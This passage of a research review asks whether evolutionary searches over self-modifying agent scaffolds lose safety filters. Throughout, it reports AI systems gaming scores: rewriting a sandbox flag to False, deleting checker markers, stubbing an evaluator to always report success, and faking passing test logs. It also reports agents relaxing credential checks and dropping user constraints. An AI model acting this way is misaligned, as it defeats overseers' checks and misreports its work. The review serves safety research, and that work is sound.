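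Hitchhiking need not raise the average chance of losing a filter that doesn't affect the score. If each rewrite has probability m of omitting the filter, and omissions are unrelated to improvements, an agent with n rewrites in its lineage still has the filter with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. With m at 2% and 20 rewrites, about a third of searches would return an agent without it. Hitchhiking makes the losses more sudden, because the descendants of one successful variant without the filter can take over and leave almost no variants that have it. The average chance of loss would rise if large rewrites were more likely both to omit the filter and to produce big improvements, which seems plausible because a proposer that replaces a whole file has more opportunities to do both.

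The same process can preserve a filter that lowers scores. If the best improvement appears in a variant that still has the filter, that variant's descendants may spread even though the filter lowers their scores by 2 points. The filter is then safe from selection until one of them loses it. A proposer that can read the whole archive might also put the filter back into a successful variant, although a search for higher scores gives it no reason to do so.

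To establish hitchhiking in a real search, researchers would need the lineage and the changes made at each step. Late variants that lack a filter may have inherited the loss from one ancestor or lost the filter separately. Gong and colleagues similarly argue that finding the same safety failure in several descendants does not establish that they inherited it. Researchers could measure the filter's effect on the score by restoring it in the final agent and rerunning the benchmark. If the score stays the same over enough runs, the filter probably disappeared through hitchhiking or drift.

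### The argument that selection removes safety filters

Lin and colleagues make the most direct case that selection removes constraints. They argue that a filter can lower an agent's score by slowing it down or rejecting outputs that would have scored well, and that selection then promotes variants without the filter. They argue the same for tools. Checks on inputs, outputs and permissions take time and make tools less flexible, so selection should favor tools without them unless the score includes safety.

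This argument is sound as a conditional. If a filter lowers the score, some rewrites omit it and nothing else protects it, variants without it will have an advantage. But Lin and colleagues often state the conclusion more strongly, writing that "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away." Some safety features don't lower the score on a given benchmark, and others may raise it. A filter that slows the agent lowers the score only if the score counts time or tasks run out of time. As evidence that safety generally lowers performance, they cite research on how safety training affects a model's reasoning, which doesn't tell us how much a filter in a scaffold would lower the score.

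They also calculate that a 1% loss of safety compliance per generation would compound to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right, but it uses the formula for omission without selection, (1 − m)ⁿ, with m set to 1%. Such a constant loss could occur even if safety had no effect on the score.

The experiments by Lin and colleagues test a different threat. They gave 40 malicious payloads to two agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, with GPT-5 as the model. Hermes automatically turns its experience into new skills, and all 40 payloads persisted this way. OpenClaw held the proposed changes until a user approved them, which stopped all 40. One payload aimed to remove a guardrail and succeeded in all three runs on Hermes, but an attacker had supplied that instruction, and the guardrail was not lost through competition between variants. The experiments show that unsafe changes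 can persist in a self-modifying agent, but Lin and colleagues only argue, and do not demonstrate, that ordinary selection for performance removes safety filters.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in their survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*. They argue that an update's success on a task is not a reason to trust it everywhere, and that selection can retain unsafe updates if it leaves out relevant constraints. They describe this as a possible mechanism and explicitly do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict. Their position fits the model better, since what happens to the filter depends on the sign of c.

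### Experiments with planted rules and costly checks

No one appears to have published an experiment that puts a working safety filter with a known performance penalty into a scaffold search and tracks whether the filter survives selection on an ordinary benchmark score. The closest evidence comes from experiments on harmful instructions, programs that must respect permissions, and unsafe habits that agents have already acquired.

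Rong He planted three rules in a written playbook that were mistakes rather than safeguards. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 180 questions by following the playbook and then rewrote it. One planted rule required rounding arithmetic results to the nearest ten, which cut accuracy on arithmetic from 80% to 27%. Another required writing counts in words, which cut accuracy on counting from 90% to 0%. The third prescribed the wrong wording for answers about navigation, but the model did not follow it, so it did not reduce accuracy. Overall accuracy was 79.4% with the clean playbook and 53.3% with the planted rules.

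In each of 28 trials, the model was given one question it had failed and the correct answer, and it rewrote the playbook once. The rounding rule usually stopped doing damage after the model was shown a rounding failure. In five of six such cases, the model correctly identified the rule as too broad and restricted it, for instance to questions that asked for rounding. The rule about counts was very damaging, but it survived all 12 rewrites that followed failures it had caused. The model often attributed these failures to not following the rule, and in two cases it made the rule firmer. When another prompt explicitly allowed changes to such rules, only 1 of 11 rewrites neutralised the rule about counts.

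Selection therefore can't remove a rule, however much it hurts performance, unless someone or something proposes a version without it, and a proposer that misunderstands the failure may never do so. The rounding results also suggest that a command filter might stay in place while a proposer adds exceptions for whatever it blocked during the search. Some exceptions would be reasonable, such as permission to delete an old build, but others could leave the filter blocking very little.

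The free navigation rule disappeared in only 1 of the 28 rewrites that followed a specific failure, but in 7 of the 10 rewrites where the model received only the name of a weak category or no evidence at all. These are small numbers from one small model, but they suggest that the omission rate depends heavily on how the proposer works. If the rates stayed constant, a rule would have about a 50% chance of surviving 19 rewrites at the lower rate and less than a 3% chance of surviving three at the higher rate.

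The second study added selection. The same model started with a playbook containing only the rounding rule, which now cut its accuracy on arithmetic from 90% to 10%. Arithmetic made up a sixth of the questions, so the rule lowered overall accuracy by about 13 points. The study compared GEPA with two kinds of eight-step search on a similar budget. The eight-step searches kept a rewrite if it did not lower the score on a validation set. All three methods removed the rule, which raised accuracy on new questions by 13.3 to 14.5 points on average. This is direct evidence that selection can quickly remove a rule that greatly reduces accuracy. The effect of a safety filter that lowers accuracy by 2 points would be much harder to detect, and a proposer might also treat the filter differently because of its purpose.

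*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines safety more directly. Its experiment followed programs for 12 generations in 288 sets of matched conditions, which combined four families of tasks, three original editors, two prices for a version query and 12 random seeds. The original programs already completed the permitted tasks correctly, so later versions could improve only by doing the same work at a lower service cost. Skipping a check could look like an efficiency gain, so the experiment used independent hidden tests to measure whether the programs still acted safely.

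The clearest difference appeared in tasks that required consent. Safety fell at first, when validation used only part of the public test suite, and recovered after validation switched to the full suite in the fourth generation. The recovery was much stronger when the founder's editor made the changes than when an inherited editor did. Failures appeared in similar numbers of lineages under both arrangements, but fewer lineages stayed unsafe with the founder's editor. One explanation is that skipping a consent check saved money under the partial tests but caused failures under the full ones, so selection would have opposed the check at first and favoured it later. The experiment measured safe behaviour rather than how long a particular piece of checking code survived, so it does not estimate m or s for such code.

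Unsafe features that don't affect the score can also persist. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, took one agent from each of three self-modifying systems after it had learned to write insecure code, and let it evolve further. On benchmarks that neither rewarded nor penalised insecure code, all three agents kept writing it. On benchmarks designed to penalise it, one agent wrote it less often and the other two stopped writing it in the tests. One agent per system is too few to estimate rates reliably, but the results suggest that a feature the score ignores can last for several generations. The same inertia might preserve a safety filter that doesn't affect the score, but it would also preserve the filter's absence after a search had lost it.

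### Traits lost under relaxed selection

Selection on a trait relaxes when the trait no longer helps an organism but does little harm, and reverses when the trait starts to reduce survival or reproduction. According to the review *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, reversed selection is more likely than relaxed selection to reduce or eliminate a behaviour. Under relaxed selection, the behaviour may last for many generations while mutations slowly erode it.

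In arthropods that have switched to asexual reproduction, female sexual traits appear to have declined more than male ones. Females no longer need these traits, which may still reduce their fitness, while males have become so rare that selection hardly acts on theirs. By analogy, evolutionary search may be more likely to remove a command filter that makes the agent fail benchmark tasks than one that has no effect on the benchmark.

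Genomes show a similar association. *Human Follicular Mites* found that, across a wider group of mites, selection on genes had relaxed more often than it had intensified. On branches of the family tree with gene loss, 75% of the genes showed relaxed selection. The study suggests that relaxed selection may have helped shrink the mites' genomes, but the association alone does not establish this.

The comparison with biology is least reliable in how new variants arise. A proposer that has read about a blocked command may edit the filter for that reason, whereas mutations do not become more common because they would be useful. The omission rate m would then be higher the more the filter reduces performance, and the filter could disappear faster than the model above predicts.

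It is unclear how much foresight proposers have in practice. Rong He tested this with an idea from a classic genetics experiment, which asked whether bacteria mutate in response to the conditions that select them. In 145 edits by the Darwin Gödel Machine, the new agent solved the failed task that had prompted the edit 8.3% of the time and its parent's other failed tasks 11.6% of the time, so there was no sign that the edits targeted the failure. Simulations using random edits with an average effect of zero also produced scores similar to the real ones, so mutation and selection describe that system surprisingly well. However, Qwen3-4B's edits did respond to the evidence: when it rewrote the clean playbook after seeing a failed question and its answer, it fixed that question 52% of the time and other failures 27% of the time.

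A language model may also keep a filter because it recognises that the filter exists to prevent damage, even when removing it would raise the score. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments with a modified Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make its tools skip a security check by default, although it could not pass the benchmark otherwise. But the same model adopted the unsafe behaviour in the other two systems tested. In one of them, it described the behaviour as a security problem and proposed a safer version, yet the unsafe instruction survived to the final agent.

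A careful proposer would still help, but only modestly if removing the filter brings a steady advantage. Suppose that advantage is 15% and the proposer drops the filter in 1% of rewrites. In the model, half of a large population lacks the filter after about 19 rounds. If the proposer drops it in only 0.1% of rewrites, this takes about 36 rounds. The tenfold reduction in omissions less than doubles the time because selection multiplies the ones that still occur.

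## Constraints lost when a model rewrites code and prompts

The earliest evidence on how often a proposer leaves out a safeguard comes from *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023), a system that predates most of the searches described above. In it, GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote the program that was calling it. The program limited its own spending, and some of the rewrites dropped those limits. Later work has looked for similar losses in prompts, with newer models and better counts.

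### The Self-Taught Optimizer

The program that does the rewriting is called an improver. It takes a measure of quality u, which the paper calls the utility, a solution s (in practice a piece of code) and a language model L. It returns a new solution,

s′ = I(u, s, L)

ideally one with a much higher utility than s. The seed improver, which the researchers wrote themselves, was short. It asked the model for several better versions of s, scored each one and returned the best. It received the utility both as a function it could call and as a text description, mostly source code, which it pasted into its request to the model.

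An improver is itself a piece of code, so an improver can also improve improvers, provided there is a way to score them. Zelikman and colleagues defined the meta-utility of an improver as the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks D:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

The recursion then puts the improver in the place of the solution:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

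In the first round, the seed improver prompts GPT-4 for better versions of its own code, scores each version by how well it improves solutions to the tasks, and returns the best one. That version then repeats the process on its own code. The system has no archive and carries only one improver from round to round, but each round still selects among several variants. GPT-4's weights stay frozen.

The main test task was learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, and its label indicates whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. Some training labels are wrong, and the solution must predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, average accuracy on new instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. An improver from the fourth round also beat the seed on five other tasks. On 3SAT, a standard logic problem, it raised the success rate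 from 21.2% to 75.1%. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell.

### What happened to the budget limits

The experiment limited how often an improver could call the utility and the language model, and how many answers it could request per model call. These limits controlled costs rather than harm, but a search can lose them in the same ways it can lose a safety hook.

At first the researchers did not strictly enforce the limits. Most of the early programs stayed within them anyway, but those that exceeded them performed better, so the improver ranked them higher. The process therefore selected against a constraint that lowered the score, even though nobody had asked for programs that exceeded the limits.

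GPT-4 also often left out limits written in the seed improver when it revised the code, and described the change as "simplification". The improver received the language model as an object with a fixed allowance of calls. In at least one proposal, GPT-4 left that object unchanged but tried to create a new one with a larger allowance, which a reviewer looking only for deleted limits could have missed.

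Zelikman and colleagues give no counts for these observations, which show that each kind of loss can happen but not how common it is. They first put the budget instructions in the seed improver's prompt, but later rounds removed the instructions and tried to game the score, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the utility. The improver receives this description as an input, so rewriting the improver does not rewrite the limits.

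The paper acknowledges that the move put the limits further from the code GPT-4 was editing, so the model might be less likely to take them into account. The description also only informs the model. A rewritten improver could leave it out of its requests, and GPT-4 would no longer see the limits. A limit is binding only if code outside the improver enforces it. In one version of the meta-utility, for example, a counter returns a score of zero once the improver has used up its calls.

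### The sandbox test

Zelikman and colleagues also measured how often a rewrite switched off a safety setting. They added a sandbox flag, "use_sandbox=True", to the line of the seed improver that scores a solution. They then had each model write 10,000 independent improvements of this seed and searched the text for "use_sandbox=False" or "exec(", a Python command that runs code directly. In a second version, they added a comment beside the flag warning the model not to change it.

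| Model | Rewrites with either string | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12% | 0.17% |

The warning made no statistically significant difference for either model. In one example, GPT-4 changed the flag to False and replaced the warning with the comment "Use more efficient scoring mechanism". In another, its code ran every solution outside the sandbox to rank them, then reran the best ones inside it, too late to prevent any damage. The researchers found no mention of anything malicious in the model's plans. The stated reason was efficiency or something similar.

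These percentages describe only proposed programs. The researchers did not run any of the 10,000 programs or use a score to decide which ones to keep. The string search could also miscount. It would flag a program that contained "exec(" but never ran that line, and miss one that turned off the sandbox with different wording.

Small rates can still add up over a long lineage. If every rewrite had the same independent 0.42% chance of such a change, the chance of at least one in 80 successive rewrites would be about 29%. At GPT-3.5's rate, it would be about 9%. Real searches are unlikely to satisfy these assumptions. Every rewrite in the test started from the same seed, but later rewrites in a search start from code that has already changed. Selection could also raise or lower the share of variants without the sandbox.

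The Self-Taught Optimizer also produced an early case of a faulty score. The first version of the parity task calculated accuracy by counting the matches between predictions and correct labels and dividing by the number of test examples. When some programs returned their predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, the formula reported an accuracy of over 1000% instead of raising an error. The numerical library probably compared every prediction with every label. With 20 test examples, that makes 400 comparisons, and if half of them match, the formula gives 200/20, or 1000%. The formula rewarded an output that the researchers had not anticipated, but no program had removed a constraint.

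### How prompt optimisers change instructions

Prompts are easier to follow through a search than code because anyone can read the first and last versions. In many published examples, the prompts grow. Agrawal and colleagues began one GEPA run with a single sentence naming the inputs and output of a search-query module, and ended with a long guide containing a list of lessons, worked examples and strategy advice. According to *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA prompts for scientific reasoning roughly doubled in length, mostly by gaining domain knowledge and warnings about common mistakes. One set of prompts for formal mathematics gained a procedure for handling false statements, so that the model would not invent proofs of them. A search can therefore add safeguards as well as lose them, at least when the safeguard helps with the task.

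How much of the old text survives depends partly on which edits the proposer is allowed to make. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), which trained the model's weights alongside the prompts, restricted the proposer to small, targeted edits. GEPA then almost never rewrote the seed prompt. It kept the original role and output format and added a growing list of things to avoid. A safety rule in the seed would have a good chance of surviving such a search, although the prompt would also contain many newer instructions.

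New instructions can also work against old ones. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA on competition mathematics with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The seed prompt was an instruction to solve the problem and box the final answer. The evolved prompt was an instruction to reason internally and output only the boxed answer, with a warning that any explanatory text would count as incorrect. Accuracy on 250 new problems rose from 85.2% to 90.8%.

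Giummarra and colleagues then checked every problem whose result had changed. Eighteen had gone from wrong to right, and four from right to wrong. In twelve of the eighteen, the original prompt had let the model use up its output allowance without giving a usable answer. In the other six, the original answer was correct but in a format the scorer did not accept. They found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty reasoning.

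The score did improve under the benchmark's rules, but the output lost the explanation that a person could have used to check the answer. The scorer checked only the boxed answer, so an explanation used up output without raising the score. The seed had no rule requiring an explanation, so this search did not delete one. If it had, the same scoring would have favored removing the rule. The researchers' handwritten comparison prompt did ask the model to show its main steps, and it scored 87.2%.

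In their other task, answering questions about a set of paragraphs, GEPA's prompt for DeepSeek made "never return an empty response" its most important rule and told the model to guess even when it was unsure. That makes sense if a blank answer scores zero, but it would undermine a different safeguard, a rule telling an agent to stop or ask when it lacks information. The new prompt did not improve results on new questions, scoring 80.9% compared with 81.5% for the seed. It had won on the validation set by 1.3 points, less than one would expect from picking the top scorer among nine equally good candidates. On the same task with a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA returned the seed unchanged.

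### When the aim is a shorter prompt

Long prompts cost money to run, so some developers use the search to shorten them. Vashisht, Hu and Yang did this for an agent that DoorDash, a delivery company, provides to merchants (*Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents*, 2026). The agent's instructions and tool descriptions came to 36,336 tokens (words or parts of words). GEPA cut this by 3.5% to 7.6%, depending on the model, with no detectable loss of correctness on new tasks. Many of the edits were harmless, such as merging two overlapping bans on plain-text lists and tables into one sentence.

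They expected the search to delete important rules too. If the score rewards brevity and few test tasks depend on a mandatory rule, removing the rule saves tokens and causes few test failures. They gave a score of zero to any candidate that broke a mandatory rule, and used length only to choose between equally correct candidates.

One deletion nearly got through. A candidate dropped a block of instructions about which store identifier to send to the sales tools, and a check for lost performance rejected it. A later candidate in the same lineage inherited the deletion, but this time the check passed it because the batch of tasks did not exercise the rule. A second check, which searched for the rule's wording, also passed it because a similar instruction appeared elsewhere in the prompt. Only a separate test of the sales instructions showed that their score had fallen from 0.90 to 0.00.

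The lost block was a business rule, not a safety rule, and losing it lowered the score because it ruined a measurable part of the agent's work. Losing a ban on a rare but dangerous action might not lower the score.

### Does safety text that does not affect the score survive?

Liu and Long (2026) tested this most directly in *Masked Erosion*. Their agent worked in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with notes that contained login details. In some tasks, the note for the app it needed held another person's working credentials, which the task did not require. There were four written safeguards against misuse: a label naming each note's owner, an instruction to compare a noted credential with the user's own, an instruction to check the account after logging in, and a ban on acting for anyone else.

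Three runs of unmodified GEPA scored only task success, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as both the agent and the proposer. GEPA rewrote the credential rules 45 times, and a language model judge flagged 17 of these rewrites as weakening a check. The researchers read the flagged rewrites and found that 13 had replaced a check with a stricter rule and only 2 had relaxed one. GEPA kept neither of those 2, and all three final scaffolds contained the original credential rules word for word.

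This is somewhat encouraging, but one of the three final scaffolds was the unchanged starting scaffold, and none of the runs clearly improved performance on new tasks. GEPA also edits one part of the scaffold at a time, so a winning lineage with only a few edits may never have changed the credential rules. A longer or more successful search would have given those rules more chances to change.

In the other two final scaffolds, GEPA had rewritten the template for the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored credentials when needed. With DeepSeek, the intact rules still prevented misuse. Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one scaffold and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original scaffold. The judge had marked every safeguard as intact in both rewritten scaffolds, so keeping a rule's wording did not guarantee its effect, as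 with the deliberately harmful GEPA prompts described earlier. Because the numbers are small and the harm came from only a few tasks, So and colleagues treat this as a case study.

The same model weakened safeguards more often when it received other kinds of rewriting jobs:

| Job given to the proposer | Rewrites flagged as weakening a safeguard | Flags confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Add task tips at the end | 0 of 40 | None to check |
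| Rewrite the full text, as GEPA does | 8 of 50 | 1 of 3 checked |
| Consolidate the text | 11 of 50 | 2 of 3 checked |
| Make the scaffold cheaper to run | 12 of 50 | 3 of 3 checked |

There are too few hand checks to correct the rates precisely. If only a third of the flags for full rewrites are right, the true rate is about 5%, close to the 2 in 45 from the GEPA runs. The rate for cost-cutting could be near the full 24%. These figures are far above the 0.42% for GPT-4's sandbox flag, but the tests differ too much to conclude that newer models drop constraints more often. Zelikman and colleagues searched for two exact strings in code, while So and colleagues counted any weakening of a written rule. The differences within the table are more informative because they come from a single model and scaffold. They suggest that the omission rate depends heavily on whether the proposer adds text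 or reworks it.

### Checks that become conditional

A proposer told to cut costs rarely deleted a safeguard but usually rewrote the check inside it. One rewrite kept the account check after login but limited it to cases where the note's owner was "uncertain or not clearly you", so the agent would check only when it already suspected a problem. When this check was the only safeguard, the agent misused credentials in 63% of runs with the rewrite, compared with 38% with the original wording.

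So and colleagues ran this proposer in full searches that kept edits based on task success. The searches kept ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. Their titles included "Streamline credential verification" and "Conditional post-login identity check", which recall the "simplification" and "efficiency" that GPT-4 gave as reasons three years earlier. The ten edits raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 16.3). Relaxing the checks therefore seems to have helped, probably because the agent had only 15 steps per task and each check used some of them. However, this proposer was looking for savings, so these searches do not show how often a proposer aiming only at task success would find the same edits.

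The same work comes close to the experiment missing from the discussion of selection above, with working safeguards that have a known effect on performance in a search that rewards task success. In most of its 411 searches, the program itself deleted one safeguard at random in each generation, and the keeping rule determined whether the deletion stayed. The results therefore show whether selection keeps such deletions, but not how often a proposer would make them.

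In AppWorld, the safeguards had almost no effect on task success. A rule that kept any variant solving more of the 40 tasks than its parent accepted 48% of the edits that deleted a safeguard. Chance explains most of these acceptances, because the agent's results varied between runs and the same rule would have accepted about 40% of edits that changed nothing. Within eight generations, five of six searches had reached a scaffold without adequate protection, which the researchers defined as harm in more than 5% of the risky tasks. When scores are this noisy, requiring a variant to beat its parent does little to protect a safeguard that barely affects task success.

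A second environment, OpsSim, simulates a service in which careless clean-up commands delete entries that are still in use. With a limit of three steps per task, the full set of safeguards cut DeepSeek's success on harmless tasks from 100% to 30%, and 11 of 12 searches with the same keeping rule lost protection. With a limit of four steps, the safeguards did not reduce this success rate in the calibration runs, and 5 of 12 searches lost protection.

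So and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that kept a variant only if its improvement was statistically significant. This prevented most accidental losses of safeguards, but not losses that raised success. When a safeguard lowered success by 15 points, all six searches that tested 20 tasks per generation kept it, and all six that tested 40 lost it. This supports the earlier calculation that better measurement helps a search find and remove a filter that lowers success.

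Losing a rule does not always change what an agent does. When the sentence about asking for confirmation was removed from the instructions in a customer-service benchmark, DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes it made. In such cases the safe behaviour comes from the model, so the missing sentence would matter only if someone later used the scaffold with a model that needs it.

### Losses when current agents summarise

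Context compaction, in which a long-running agent replaces its history with a summary, provides more evidence on omissions. The model decides which sentences the next version needs, much as a proposer does when it consolidates a long prompt. Unlike evolutionary search, compaction involves no selection between variants, and the constraints usually come from the user rather than the scaffold.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent obeyed at first. Then a summary of the agent's context omitted this condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted emails without approval. In that paper's tests, summaries preserved an average of only 17% of users' constraints, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

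*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between programmers and coding agents and found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can check its files for much of what it has built, but a prohibition that appeared only in the conversation is lost once the summary omits it. If proposers have a similar bias, a search would lose safety rules faster than task instructions even before selection has any effect. Nobody has yet measured this bias in a scaffold search.

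An agent may also ignore a rule that is still in its context, because models use information less well when it is buried in a long text. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from compaction, which deletes the rule before the agent decides. Both can happen to rules in evolved prompts.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that constraints disappear because the model rewrites the text, rather than because the text gets shorter. Its evidence is a simpler method that replaces old tool outputs with placeholders and leaves the remaining text unchanged. On SWE-bench Verified, agents using this method solved as many tasks as agents using written summaries, at a lower cost. The paper also describes a loss in stored memories, where a rewrite keeps a claim but drops the limits on how the agent may use it. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

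## When the search can edit what measures it

Dropping a budget limit or a credential check changes what an agent may do, but the search still measures the agent the same way. A search can also rewrite code that its score depends on. The best-documented case is a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Faked test logs and missing markers

The experiment started from a fault in the agents. When its input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to write out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent working on Django wrote a log showing six unit tests all passing in 0.001 seconds, although no test had run. The model then explained what each test had supposedly verified and why the short running time was normal. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, adds in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that such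 a log became part of the agent's context, and the agent later treated its changes as having passed the tests.

Zhang and colleagues ran a new search to remove this fault. Each variant attempted only three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that fabricates tool use on one task is likely to do so on others. The search ran for 150 iterations and used a new score, but its settings were otherwise the same as in the main experiments.

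The score relied on markers, special strings that the agent's code logged whenever a tool really ran. If a marker turned up in text that the model had written itself, the checker concluded that the model had imitated a tool call. A variant could earn two points on each task:

- up to one point for having no invented tool use in its logs
- up to one more, available only if the logs were clean, for using tools in every call to the model

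The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

The agents could not see the checking functions while they edited their code. But the lines that logged the markers were in the agents' own main file, which they could rewrite. The only protection for those lines was an instruction not to change the markers.

Two variants did well in very different ways. Node 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest score, which a variant would get with full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool use to better detect invented calls. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool call from the model's text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues consider this a partial solution without reward hacking. The distinction is hard to draw, though, because deleting the invented text keeps it from misleading the agent later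 but also removes what the checker looks for.

Node 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. In the second, the agent replaced the lines that logged the markers with lines that stored each tool's name, input and result in a new format. A person could still have read the log, but without the markers the checker could no longer detect invented tool use. Sakana AI writes that the markers disappeared in "some cases", so node 114 may not have been the only one.

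### Why removing the markers raised the score

The checker calculated the score from log markers, so an edit that deleted them could produce a perfect score without changing how often the model invented tool results.

The case is therefore weak evidence that benchmark pressure gradually removes separate safety rules. The main SWE-bench search scored agents by the number of tasks they solved, so deleting the same markers there would not have raised an agent's score. Node 114 also differs from an agent that solves more tasks after losing a command filter that hindered its work, because node 114's higher score reflected no real improvement.

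The edit's comments describe only a change of format, so it is unclear from the edit whether the model meant to defeat the checker. Either way, the agent broke an explicit instruction, and the search rewarded the result.

The researchers caught the problem because the archive stores every variant with its parent and the changes between them, so they could trace the perfect score to a particular edit. This case was easy because the lineage was short and the score attracted attention. In a lineage of dozens of edits, a reviewer could more easily overlook a change to the log format. Sakana AI acknowledges that preventing such cheating will take more work than detecting it did here.

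### Hidden and visible scoring functions

Zhang and colleagues found that reward hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions, but they give no counts. Hiding the functions did not prevent reward hacking, since node 114 came from a search that hid them. The agent could still see the markers in its own code, and it may have inferred from the instruction to leave them alone that something depended on them.

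*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports how often models cheated in tests where they solved tasks but did not rewrite scaffolds. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. One possible reason for the difference is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have given it the idea of bypassing the function and made that easier to do. But METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder and that the scaffolding was different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the scoring function.

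Some of o3's solutions tampered with the scorer. In one, o3 replaced the evaluation function with a stub that always reported success. METR also added instructions to one task and ran each wording 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but the result is consistent with the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, where an instruction also failed to protect the markers.

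A designer can instead move the scorer out of the agent's reach. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave two small language models machine-learning tasks in a workspace that also contained the evaluation script. Agents that were not told to cheat tried to change the evaluation in half of the runs. Scoring the runs with a clean copy of the script kept outside the workspace prevented these edits from affecting the result, but raised the median running time by 25% to 31%. The one-half figure is only a rough measure of cheating because it includes harmless changes to the script. The models were also far weaker than those used in current scaffold searches.

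Locking the scorer prevents only one kind of attack. In a separate test, Atinafu and Cohen used scripted attacks that always succeeded in an unprotected workspace. When they locked only the scorer, the attacker could still read the test answers during training, and when they blocked only access to the answers, it could still alter the scorer. Stopping both attacks required both protections.

### Gains that vanish in real use

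An agent can also raise its score without touching the scorer. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues that is reprinted in their *SpecBench* (2026), measures how often this happens in long searches over code. The agents rewrote solutions to programming tasks for 100 steps, in a tree search guided by a public score. Despite the paper's title, they did not edit their own scaffolds, so the results bear on what selection does to a narrow score and only indirectly on what happens to safety hooks.

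Zhao and colleagues compared each public score with a private score that was closer to real use. They counted a run as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one. In 43 tasks from KernelBench, agents tried to speed up kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. The public score was the speed-up of the kernel alone, and the private score was the training speed of a whole neural network that used it. In 10 optimisation problems from ALE-Bench, such as scheduling and packing, the public score used a limited set of test cases and the private score used the full set.

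They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 in five configurations. By their definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs counted as reward hacking. No model was consistently better. In the basic configuration, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on KernelBench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%). GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest rate on KernelBench (70.5%) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%).

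On KernelBench, the gap between public and real success grew from 26.4% after 10 search steps to 57.8% after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps capture most of the legitimate gains, and that the search then increasingly selects solutions that exploit the public score.

The five configurations differed only in when the model reviewed the search for signs of reward hacking. If it found any, the program added a warning to later prompts.

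| When the model reviewed the search | Reward hacking on KernelBench | Reward hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After each step, with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After each step, with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After each step, with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The reviews had no consistent effect. A 15% probability helped but 10% and 20% did not, so that result may be partly chance. Reviewing each new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench but the highest on ALE-Bench. None of the reviews changed the score, so the search still favoured whatever did best on the public tests.

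These rates don't estimate how often the models tried to cheat. A kernel that disables the gradients needed for training exploits the public test, but a kernel that makes a real improvement too small to speed up a whole network would count the same way. On ALE-Bench, the researchers equate reward hacking with overfitting to the public test cases.

The main experiments in SpecBench include a clearer example of selection favouring a fake program. Agents wrote 30 large programs using visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. In one search, the coding agent Codex produced a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also produced a program that recognised the visible tests and looked up stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the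 hidden ones, and the search selected it because only the visible tests counted towards its score.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, a program handled each feature correctly on its own but failed when a test combined them. Adding visible tests that combined features did not reliably help. These tests reduced the gap between visible and hidden results from 35 to 9 percentage points for a database, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points when the visible tests became more demanding.

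Zhao and colleagues also tested a much larger C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures were invalid programs that it accepted. Its developers' test suite had contained only valid programs, so nothing in it rewarded the compiler for rejecting invalid ones. Similarly, nothing rewards keeping a command filter if the benchmark never tests whether an agent refuses dangerous commands.

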